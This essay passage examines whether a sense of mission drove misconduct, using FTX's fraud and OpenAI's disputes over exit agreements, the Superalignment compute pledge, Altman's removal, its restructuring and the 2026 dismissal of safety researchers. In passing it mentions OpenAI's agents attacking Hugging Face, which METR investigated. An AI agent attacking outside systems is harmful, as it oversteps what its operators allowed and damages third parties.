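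Other motives could also explain the pauses. Lawmakers were pressing AI labs to slow down, and another widely reported attack could have lost OpenAI customers and led to lawsuits. Robinson saw the launches from inside, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. His essay appeared after all four of these decisions, so he evidently didn't think they had fixed the culture.

Some of this disagreement is about facts that OpenAI could publish. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of safety advisers recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI could report how often leaders rejected the advice, how many days of testing each team requested and received, and how many launch dates moved because a safety team asked. If dates almost never moved until after an incident, Robinson would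 look right. If they often moved because of problems that outsiders never heard about, his word "sprint" would fairly describe how the work felt but not how OpenAI made decisions.

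## What does the collapse of FTX show?

Outsiders can only guess at much of what happens before an AI lab's launch. They know far more about the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, because prosecutors questioned its senior staff in front of a jury. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said for years that he was getting rich to give the money away. If a mission can lead people into fraud, the effect should be easier to see at FTX than almost anywhere else.

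### Earning to give

Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he met William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. MacAskill told him about earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income. Bankman-Fried traded for about three years at Jane Street, a Wall Street firm, and in 2017 he and Tara Mac Aulay founded a trading firm, Alameda Research. Mac Aulay had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations. Wealthy effective altruists lent Alameda money, and many of its first employees came from the movement.

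Alameda split within months. Michael Lewis recounts in *Going Infinite* (2023) that the firm lost millions of dollars in early 2018 and for a while couldn't find about $4 million worth of the cryptocurrency XRP. Mac Aulay and other managers wanted better records and less risk. In April 2018 they confronted Bankman-Fried, failed to remove him, and left with about half the staff.

The missing XRP later turned up, and Alameda made a great deal of money, which must have made the people who left look too cautious. Because they had left, Bankman-Fried started FTX in 2019 without the colleagues most willing to stand up to him.

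### Where the customers' money went

Parker (2026), writing for the federal appeals court in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, summarized the trial evidence. After a conviction, an appeals court reads the evidence in the way most favorable to the government, so the summary presents the prosecution's case as the jury accepted it.

Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade. An exchange has an ordinary reason to give a market maker credit. But Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer, testified that he and Bankman-Fried wrote "special privileges" into the exchange's code, which let Alameda withdraw unlimited funds and gave it a $65 billion line of credit. Some of the money customers thought they were depositing with FTX went into Alameda's bank account. Meanwhile, Bankman-Fried told the public that FTX kept customers'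 funds safe and didn't invest them.

In late 2021 Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by more than $40 billion. By the following June the gap had shrunk to about $10 billion, and lenders recalled some of their loans. Caroline Ellison, who was running Alameda by then, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' money. She also said he told her to send one lender a false balance sheet. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, testified that Bankman-Fried had him backdate and falsify revenue figures.

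On November 2, 2022, a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. Bankman-Fried posted on Twitter that FTX and its assets were "fine". On November 11, FTX filed for bankruptcy because it couldn't pay those customers.

### The conviction and the appeals

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on all seven counts: two of wire fraud, two of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and one each of conspiracy to commit securities fraud, commodities fraud and money laundering. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*). Prosecutors had sought a prison term twice as long (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25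 years in prison*, 2024). Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders (Neumeister, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*, 2026). He also said Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand.

Bankman-Fried denies that he defrauded anyone. He testified that he believed Alameda could repay what it owed because it had about $10 billion more in assets than in debts, even after counting $8 billion that it owed FTX. On appeal he argued that Kaplan had wrongly stopped him from showing that his investments were sound.

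The appeals court unanimously rejected this on June 12, 2026. It relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court ruling that tricking people into a contract to get their money is fraud even if the deceiver doesn't intend them to lose any. FTX's customers were therefore victims as soon as their money went to Alameda. Kaplan had told the jury that "no amount of honest belief" that the victims would eventually benefit could excuse deliberate deception. That instruction would apply equally to someone who lied to benefit humanity.

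In April, Kaplan had refused a separate request for a new trial. Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take the case in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Former Crypto Billionaire, Appeals His Conviction* (2026), which quotes CNN. His Supreme Court lawyer, Jeffrey Fisher, told CNN that "the victims did not lose money" and that the jury never got to hear this.

Fisher has a point about the final accounts. The bankruptcy plan that a court approved in 2024 promised most customers more than 100% of their claims, but it valued those claims at the very low crypto prices of November 2022. A customer who had owned one bitcoin got back its dollar value from that month and missed the later rise in price.

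### The money that reached AI safety

Bankman-Fried and several colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with AI safety among its main causes. They hoped to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, and by September the fund had committed about $160 million. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran it, and MacAskill advised it. The whole team resigned on November 10, the day before the bankruptcy, and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

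Organizations that had already received FTX money risked having to return it, because a bankruptcy estate can try to recover payments that a failed company made before it collapsed, including gifts to people who did nothing wrong. The Alignment Research Center, the AI safety nonprofit where METR began, had received $1.25 million and decided to give it back because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The estate went to court for information about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety. Effective Ventures, which then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several related projects, agreed in 2023 to pay the estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

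FTX's largest contribution to the field was the $500 million that Bankman-Fried's companies invested in Anthropic in 2022. The estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and White notes in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal* that the proceeds helped substantially to repay customers. The shares would be worth many times as much today. Bankman-Fried was right about Anthropic's prospects, but FTX's customers had never agreed to let him invest their deposits. At the sentencing, Judge Kaplan compared him to a thief who takes the loot to Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter sentence.

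### Double or nothing

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried on a podcast whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. After some caveats about whether a second Earth would double the value, Bankman-Fried accepted the bet. Cowen objected that repeated play would almost certainly leave him with nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

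Suppose that the world starts with a value of 1. After *n* rounds, the chance that anything is left is 0.51ⁿ, and whatever is left is worth 2ⁿ. The expected value, which is the average over all possible outcomes, is therefore

0.51ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1.02ⁿ.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Value if it is | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
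| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, the expected value is about 1.22 times the starting amount, but the chance of having anything left is only about one in 840. Someone who cares only about expected value should always play another round, which makes it certain that they will eventually lose everything.

Most professional gamblers would avoid this by betting only part of their money. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow as fast as possible over the long run, a gambler would bet 51% − 49% = 2% of it each time. Bankman-Fried had argued on Twitter in 2020 that he should bet more than Kelly recommends because he planned to give his money away. A second yacht adds less to one person's life than the first, but a second million dollars' worth of malaria nets may save about as many people as the first million. This argument is sensible for a small donor to a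 huge cause, but weaker for someone who provides a large share of the money in a small field, where the best projects get funded first and a sudden loss can close whole organizations.

This view of risk helps explain why Alameda was so exposed when prices fell. Ellison testified that she warned Bankman-Fried in 2021 that more large investments could leave Alameda unable to repay its loans in a crash without using customers' money, and that he made the investments anyway.

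It doesn't by itself explain fraud. A person who loves risk can tell investors the odds and let them decide, as venture capitalists do. Nor does a calculation of expected value favor cheating, if it counts all the consequences. Suppose that someone secretly stakes $1 of other people's money on the same 51% bet, and that losing also does *D* dollars' worth of further damage, such as ruined customers, imprisoned friends and disgrace for the cause. The expected gain is

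0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × (1 + D) = 0.02 − 0.49D,

which is negative whenever *D* is more than about four cents. A consistent maximizer would have refused the bet unless the odds were much better or the further damage was almost nothing. Anyone who made such a bet with customers' deposits either left out most of the damage or never did the calculation.

### Ideology, cover or bad management?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of effective altruism, blames the ideology. She writes in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* that earning to give proved "susceptible to the 'Ends justify the means' mentality". John Ray, who took over FTX in the bankruptcy and had earlier overseen the liquidation of Enron, described what happened at FTX to Congress in December 2022 as "really old-fashioned embezzlement". On that view, the good cause was at most a disguise. Bankman-Fried blamed weak management, testifying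 that "by far the biggest mistake" was that FTX had no dedicated risk management team.

Ellison gave the best evidence for the ideological explanation. She testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian. He told her that attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" on utilitarian grounds didn't work, and that the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most good. She said that working for him had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal". When she joined Alameda, she wouldn't have believed that she would one day send false balance sheets to lenders, but she said she became more comfortable with it over time. A real fraud is unlikely to resemble the slippery slope in the laboratory experiments more closely than this.

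Ellison had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence (she later received two years), so she had a reason to say that Bankman-Fried had corrupted her. But her account of his ethics fits what he told Tyler Cowen in public before FTX collapsed.

The link between that philosophy and the crime is harder to establish. In the testimony that Parker summarizes, nobody recalls Bankman-Fried citing humanity's future at the time as a reason to take customers' money. He told the jury that the money could be repaid. The criminologist Donald Cressey found the same excuse among ordinary embezzlers in *Other People's Money* (1953). Many had told themselves, without needing a theory of ethics, that they were only borrowing.

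The spending fits Ray's explanation better than Weiss-Blatt's. The appeals court said customers' money went to real estate, political contributions, unrelated investments, Alameda's losses and a lavish lifestyle. Singh testified that he often complained to Bankman-Fried about large deals with celebrities and stadiums. The Future Fund's $160 million in commitments equals only 2% of what customers lost. A believer could defend the spending as investing first and giving later, and some of the political money supported candidates who promised to prepare for pandemics. The luxury property in the Bahamas is much harder to explain that way.

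Bankman-Fried also knew that seeming virtuous was useful. Ellison testified that he had swapped a luxury company car for a Toyota Corolla because he thought it was better for his image. A few days after the bankruptcy, the *Vox* reporter Kelsey Piper asked him in private messages whether "the ethics stuff" had been mostly a front, and he said yes, but added that this wasn't all of it. After Piper published the messages, he said some of what he had written was thoughtless or too strong. He may well have both believed in the cause and exploited it, since he had taken up earning to give as a student, long before the fraud began.

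FTX's lack of controls explains why the fraud could grow so large, but not why there were false balance sheets or why Bankman-Fried's staff say he told them to lie. Ray wrote in his first statement to the bankruptcy court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls", and a risk officer would surely have asked why one customer had a $65 billion line of credit. But Bankman-Fried could have hired a risk officer, and colleagues had pressed him for better controls in 2018.

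The testimony also shows that some of the participants knew they were doing wrong. Wang knew that using customers' money in this way was wrong because they hadn't agreed to it. Singh said he realized he was taking part in something "heinously criminal". Can Sun, FTX's general counsel, testified that Bankman-Fried asked him "to come up with legal justifications" for the missing funds and wasn't surprised to hear that the facts supported none of them. By the end, this was not ethical fading, though fading may have made the earlier steps easier.

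MacAskill, who had an obvious interest in the answer, argued in 2024 that Bankman-Fried probably hadn't made a careful calculation. He drew on *Why They Do It* (2016), for which Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School interviewed dozens of white-collar criminals and found that many had barely thought about the harm they were doing. That could describe the first transfers to Alameda, but it doesn't easily fit the false balance sheet, which someone had to design to mislead a lender.

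FTX solidly supports the weak claim that a mission doesn't protect against misconduct. The evidence for the strong claim, that a mission can contribute to misconduct, is one credible witness's account of Bankman-Fried's general views, and money, falling prices and fear of exposure are enough to explain the crime. The mission most clearly mattered in making other people trust him.

### What effective altruist leaders had heard

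In March 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in *Time* that Mac Aulay and others who left Alameda in 2018 had warned several of the movement's leaders, including MacAskill and Beckstead, about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. According to Alter's sources, they said he was dishonest, refused to adopt standard business practices and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Some felt that the leaders had treated their warnings as a personal quarrel at a start-up.

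None of the early employees in Alter's article said they had foreseen a fraud on this scale, and they had no proof of a crime. MacAskill has since said that he knew of a bitter dispute over management but of nothing that suggested fraud. Professional investors, who had good reason to examine the company, gave FTX nearly $2 billion.

But people can have good reason not to vouch for someone long before they have good reason to suspect a crime. In March 2022 MacAskill texted Elon Musk, who was thinking about buying Twitter, that Bankman-Fried might be interested in a joint effort. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied, adding that Bankman-Fried was "very dedicated to making the long-term future of humanity go well". Musk had asked whether a potential business partner was reliable, and MacAskill offered Bankman-Fried's devotion to a cause as evidence.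 A few weeks before FTX collapsed, the messages became public in a lawsuit over the purchase.

Beckstead and MacAskill, who had reportedly heard the warnings, were also helping to give away FTX's money. Both were trustees of Effective Ventures while Beckstead ran the Future Fund and MacAskill advised it. They didn't profit as shareholders would have, but asking hard questions about the donor could have cost the causes they cared about hundreds of millions of dollars. Research on moral licensing suggests that observers, too, are more lenient toward people who have done good.

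MacAskill recognized part of this on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. He wrote that some of the company's goodwill came from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting, and added, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." He also noted that he and others in the movement had long warned in print against "ends justify the means" reasoning. Those warnings are evidence against the claim that effective altruism recommended the fraud. They also show that a published principle has little effect when nobody checks whether a major donor follows it.

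### The investigation and the reforms

Effective Ventures hired an American law firm, Mintz, to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of documents. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including staff and trustees, had known about the fraud, but it didn't publish the full report. The Charity Commission for England and Wales opened an inquiry into Effective Ventures' British charity, and later reported that its trustees had acted diligently after the collapse.

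Both results are reassuring on the narrow question of whether the charity's leaders knew that customers' money was missing, but hardly anyone had accused them of that. Critics wanted to know who had heard the warnings of 2018, whom they told, and why the movement went on to make Bankman-Fried its most famous example. Mintz was also working for the organization whose trustees were among those with the most to explain.

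Rebecca Kagan, a former trustee of Effective Ventures, made this criticism publicly in April 2024, explaining that she had resigned over how the board and other leaders acted before and after the collapse. She wrote that some people had seen warning signs and not shared them, and she called for an external investigation of the movement's mistakes, with public results. But she supported the decisions to repay the estate and break up Effective Ventures. One argument against a wider inquiry was that the people involved faced lawsuits and possible claims from the estate, so lawyers advised them to say little. That was a good reason for delay in 2023, but it gets weaker as the claims are settled.

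The main reform was the breakup of Effective Ventures, which began turning its projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, into separate organizations with their own boards. Beckstead and MacAskill left the boards of Effective Ventures. A small task force that included Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism collected advice on choosing trustees, handling conflicts of interest and protecting whistleblowers, but it couldn't make any organization follow it.

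Separate boards should stop one donor's bankruptcy from threatening every project at once, and they give an employee with a complaint more places to take it. They might not have helped in 2018, when the complaints did reach influential people. Nobody had the job of recording them, checking them, and making sure that anyone about to accept the donor's money or recommend him had read them.

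## What do the disputes at OpenAI show?

People who distrusted Bankman-Fried had nobody whose job was to listen to them. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing a great deal of money if they voiced doubts about the company. Since then, leaked contracts, sworn testimony and a founder's private journal have made it easier to examine what people at OpenAI promised, what they did, and how they justified it at the time.

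### The exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety, refused, although he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. Many technology companies offer departing employees extra pay for a promise like this, but people leaving OpenAI risked losing pay they already owned.

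Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said that the provision embarrassed him, that he hadn't known about it and should have, and that staff had been fixing the paperwork for about a month.

Piper then published some of the documents. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, who had run the personnel department, had signed a letter giving a departing employee 60 days to sign a release or lose their equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. In April 2023 Altman had signed the papers that set up the company holding employees' equity, and those papers gave OpenAI broad power to cancel the equity or block its sale. Kwon took the blame for not catching the problem sooner. On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity, and it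 released them from the promise not to criticize it unless the promise was mutual.

Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew about the provision, since chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in a 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor. Messages between Altman and the lawyers who drafted the papers would be much better evidence.

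OpenAI's record of never taking anyone's equity is a weak defense, because if nearly everyone signed, we would expect few or no cancellations even if the threat was serious. Piper also reported that an OpenAI representative warned one hesitant employee that refusing could affect their equity, and added, "we're just doing things by the book." That warning misled the employee about their own pay unless OpenAI did mean to enforce the provision, in which case Altman was announcing a new policy.

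The secrecy also mattered to people outside the company, who were relying on insiders to warn them about dangerous AI. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories gave few details. That criticism is fair, but one would expect few details from people bound by such agreements. A company does need some confidentiality to protect its technical secrets, but it has no similar need to stop former employees from saying that they think it is reckless.

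### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team, which had existed for about ten months. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Days later Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

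Kahn also reported that OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%. The amount of computing power promised depends heavily on the method. The table uses invented numbers, in which OpenAI has 100 units of computing power in the first year and the total triples every year. The company's real capacity also grew fast. The table gives the team's units under four readings of the promise, with its share of the company's total in brackets.

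| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything, every year | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) |
| A fifth of the 2023 level, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) |
| 20 units in total, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| 20 units in total, mostly late | 1 (1%) | 2 (0.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 12 (0.4%) |

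The words "secured to date" rule out the reading in the first row, though many people who heard "20%" probably imagined it. Under the second reading, the team should have had a fifth of the 2023 capacity from the start, so if Kahn's sources were right, OpenAI broke its promise. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have refused nearly every request in the first year and still been on schedule.

When OpenAI broke up the team, it said it would spread the work across its other research groups, and the four years don't end until July 2027. It could settle much of the argument by publishing how much computing power it has given to this research since 2023.

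The team's shortage of chips could have arisen without anyone deciding to break the promise. Chips were scarce, and each of the team's requests had to compete with the immediate needs of ChatGPT, which had become hugely popular. A manager who turned down one request could easily have seen this as ordinary scheduling. Leike was well placed to remind people of the promise, but his most powerful ally, Sutskever, had lost his board seat in November 2023.

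### The removal of Sam Altman

Sutskever lost his board seat after he and three other directors removed Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples.

More detail came out in 2026, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought against the company. Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had also prepared a 52-page document for the board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Helen Toner, another director, testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's removal and that the board was concerned about his honesty and his resistance to its oversight (Fortune, 2026). When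 Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether people he had done business with had called him a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that" (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

Sutskever's document is good evidence of what he believed in 2023, because he wrote it before the crisis. It is weaker evidence of what Altman did. Sutskever said in a deposition that much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he hadn't checked some of it with the people involved.

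After Altman's return, a new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his removal. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the removal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances, and that Altman's conduct hadn't required it. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the firm weighed the evidence. The same is true of Mintz's investigation of Effective Ventures.

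Both sides appealed to the mission during the crisis. According to Sutskever's deposition, executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She had a point, because under its Charter OpenAI's main duty is to humanity, and a company that endangers humanity shouldn't survive just because its staff want it to. But the board could use the same argument to excuse almost any damage it did by acting hastily. The executives' argument was also convenient for them, because it implied that their own jobs were essential to humanity's future.

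The board kept its plans from Altman, and Sutskever sent his document by disappearing email because he feared a leak. Directors investigating a chief executive often have good reason for secrecy, but here it also prevented Altman from answering the accusations before the vote and left the board badly prepared to explain itself to the staff afterward.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. They may have sincerely thought that saving the company was best for the world, but many also had a lot of money at stake, because they expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The letter alone is not enough to tell which mattered more. Even Sutskever signed it, and according to Fortune, he testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

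The directors had the legal power to remove Altman, but he was back within five days because the staff and Microsoft were powerful enough to undo his removal.

### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Musk sued over an older grievance, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had paid to support. The case revealed records of the founders' reasoning from long before OpenAI was rich.

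An email from January 2016, a month after OpenAI's launch, is the clearest example of someone using the mission to justify departing from a public ideal. Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, because sharing its work could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. It was "totally OK to not share the science", he wrote, although sharing everything was the right strategy for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup", and OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 to show that he had agreed. The safety argument may well have been right, but recruits who joined because of OpenAI's openness would have wanted to know that its leaders already expected to limit it.

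By 2017 the founders thought they needed a for-profit arm to raise enough money, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026). They disagreed over who would control it. Altman testified that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with his car company, Tesla, and wanted control to pass to his children after his death (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026)). In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they feared he would end up with "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. In the same email they asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

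In his journal from those months, Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and then asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) also reports his view that accepting Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". He wrote about both control and money, and we can't tell from these entries which mattered more to him.

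In November 2017 Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote in his journal that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit if they were going to change it three months later. In another entry, which Local News Matters quotes, he predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". At the trial Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, confronted Brockman with these entries and with his fortune of about $30 billion.

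OpenAI has said that Musk's side took the journal out of context. Brockman was worrying about something that hadn't happened yet, and OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, more than a year after the assurance and after Musk had left the board. People can honestly change their minds in that time. Still, the entries show that Brockman saw the ethical problem clearly while he was deciding what to do.

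The trial didn't settle whether he and Altman had done anything wrong. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury of nine deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. Musk had three years to bring his claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and he filed in 2024. He argued that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit subsidiary dated from 2019 (Daily Journal).

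Michigan Public reports that OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk's $38 million in donations came with no conditions, that he had supported a for-profit subsidiary himself, and that he was trying to harm a competitor of xAI, his own company. The jury didn't have to decide any of these arguments. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal.

OpenAI's later restructuring was a separate decision, watched by different people. In December 2024 the company proposed to become a public benefit corporation that its nonprofit would no longer control. It said it needed a more conventional structure to raise the huge sums its mission required. Money was at stake, because the Japanese investor SoftBank could halve a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of 2025.

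Goldman reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that former employees warned the restructuring plan was a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit's mission. Twelve former employees also filed a brief in Musk's case, with a declaration from Markov. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and the restructuring went ahead on that basis in October. Unlike the directors in 2023, the attorneys general didn't depend on OpenAI's staff or investors for their power.

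### Three dismissals in October 2026

The next dispute is over whether OpenAI punished three safety researchers for putting safety first. On October 1, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on that investigation, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

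OpenAI accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It later said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI didn't directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026).

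Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they had acted within the company's norms. Their cases differ a good deal.

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
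- Balesni was working with other companies to preserve "monitorability", which means being able to follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes while it works. He says he kept his managers informed, coordinated with directors and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she says she asked the IT department to remove it, but they failed to. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

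All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site. They also mention a rumor about a board-level memo and say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Either side could have engaged in mission-driven rationalization. Managers embarrassed by what outsiders had learned could have persuaded themselves that the problem was "trust", a word vague enough to cover both leaking a trade secret and telling an evaluator something awkward. They could also have told themselves that safety work depends on secrecy, which is sometimes true because details of a model's weaknesses can help attackers.

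The researchers wrote that "AI is not a normal technology, and OpenAI is not a normal company". People who believe this may start to feel that normal confidentiality rules don't apply to them. The researchers also wrote that they had acted in line with OpenAI's mission, but that doesn't answer the charge that they broke the company's rules. If they knowingly sent out protected information because they thought safety mattered more than the rules, they were appealing to a higher loyalty, even if they were right to do it.

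Both accounts could be partly true. A written rule may have forbidden something that everyone did, as with the Army's training reports. Even if the three broke a rule, OpenAI could have punished them selectively because their work was inconvenient.

### What evidence would decide it?

Most of the disputed facts should be in OpenAI's own records.

| Record | What would support OpenAI | What would support the researchers |
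|---|---|---|
| Rules in force when they shared information | A clear ban on what they did | No rule, or one that OpenAI wrote later |
| Messages to METR and other outsiders | Secrets that the work didn't require | Only relevant material, with sensitive details removed |
| Messages to managers and directors | Warnings that they ignored | Approval of the contacts |
| Logs of the executive's email account | Repeated reading of private messages | One mistake, with a prompt report and an earlier request to remove access |
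| Treatment of similar breaches by other staff | Dismissals outside the safety team too | Milder penalties, or none |

It would also help to know when OpenAI began its investigation. Bot Mutiny, citing CNBC, reports that all three had posted publicly in September about safety or the need to slow down. If the investigation started before those posts, they can't have caused it, although earlier complaints inside the company might have. Speaking out doesn't seem to have been enough to get someone fired, since 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about pacing AI development, according to Korbak and colleagues. But few of them would also have been working closely with outside evaluators.

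OpenAI has some good reasons not to publish personnel records, including its employees' privacy. It could still let an independent reviewer read them and announce the findings, if the researchers agreed. As of October 11, Bot Mutiny had identified no outside review that had tested either account.

The dismissals do some damage no matter who is right, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell what they are still allowed to do, and the cautious ones will say less to evaluators. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and an internal memo says the company agrees with their recommendations. They also asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI can do both without admitting any fault over the dismissals.

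### Fading, money or control?

The exit agreements are the best candidate for ethical fading, at least among the people who sent them out. Someone in the personnel department who calls a lifetime ban on criticism "the book" is probably thinking about paperwork. Whoever drafted the agreements is harder to excuse, because the rule against revealing them suggests that someone had thought about how they would look. A desire to protect the company's reputation is enough to explain that rule. Nobody has produced a message from the time that defended the terms as good for humanity.

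The computing pledge could also fit fading, since a series of small scheduling decisions can break a large promise without anyone noticing. It could equally reflect goal pressure, like the constant launches that David Robinson gave as a reason for resigning, or a vague promise that two groups honestly understood differently. Minutes of the meetings where managers refused the team's requests would help distinguish these explanations. It would suggest fading if nobody mentioned the 20%, but if someone did and the others answered that the next product mattered more for the mission, that would be rationalization.

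Ethical fading doesn't explain the founders' quarrel or the removal of Altman. Brockman worried in his journal about being dishonest, and the directors argued almost entirely about honesty. In both cases people wanted control of a powerful company and distrusted anyone else who might get it. Many of them also stood to become very rich. They may have believed everything they said about humanity, but a struggle over a valuable company without such a mission could have gone much the same way.

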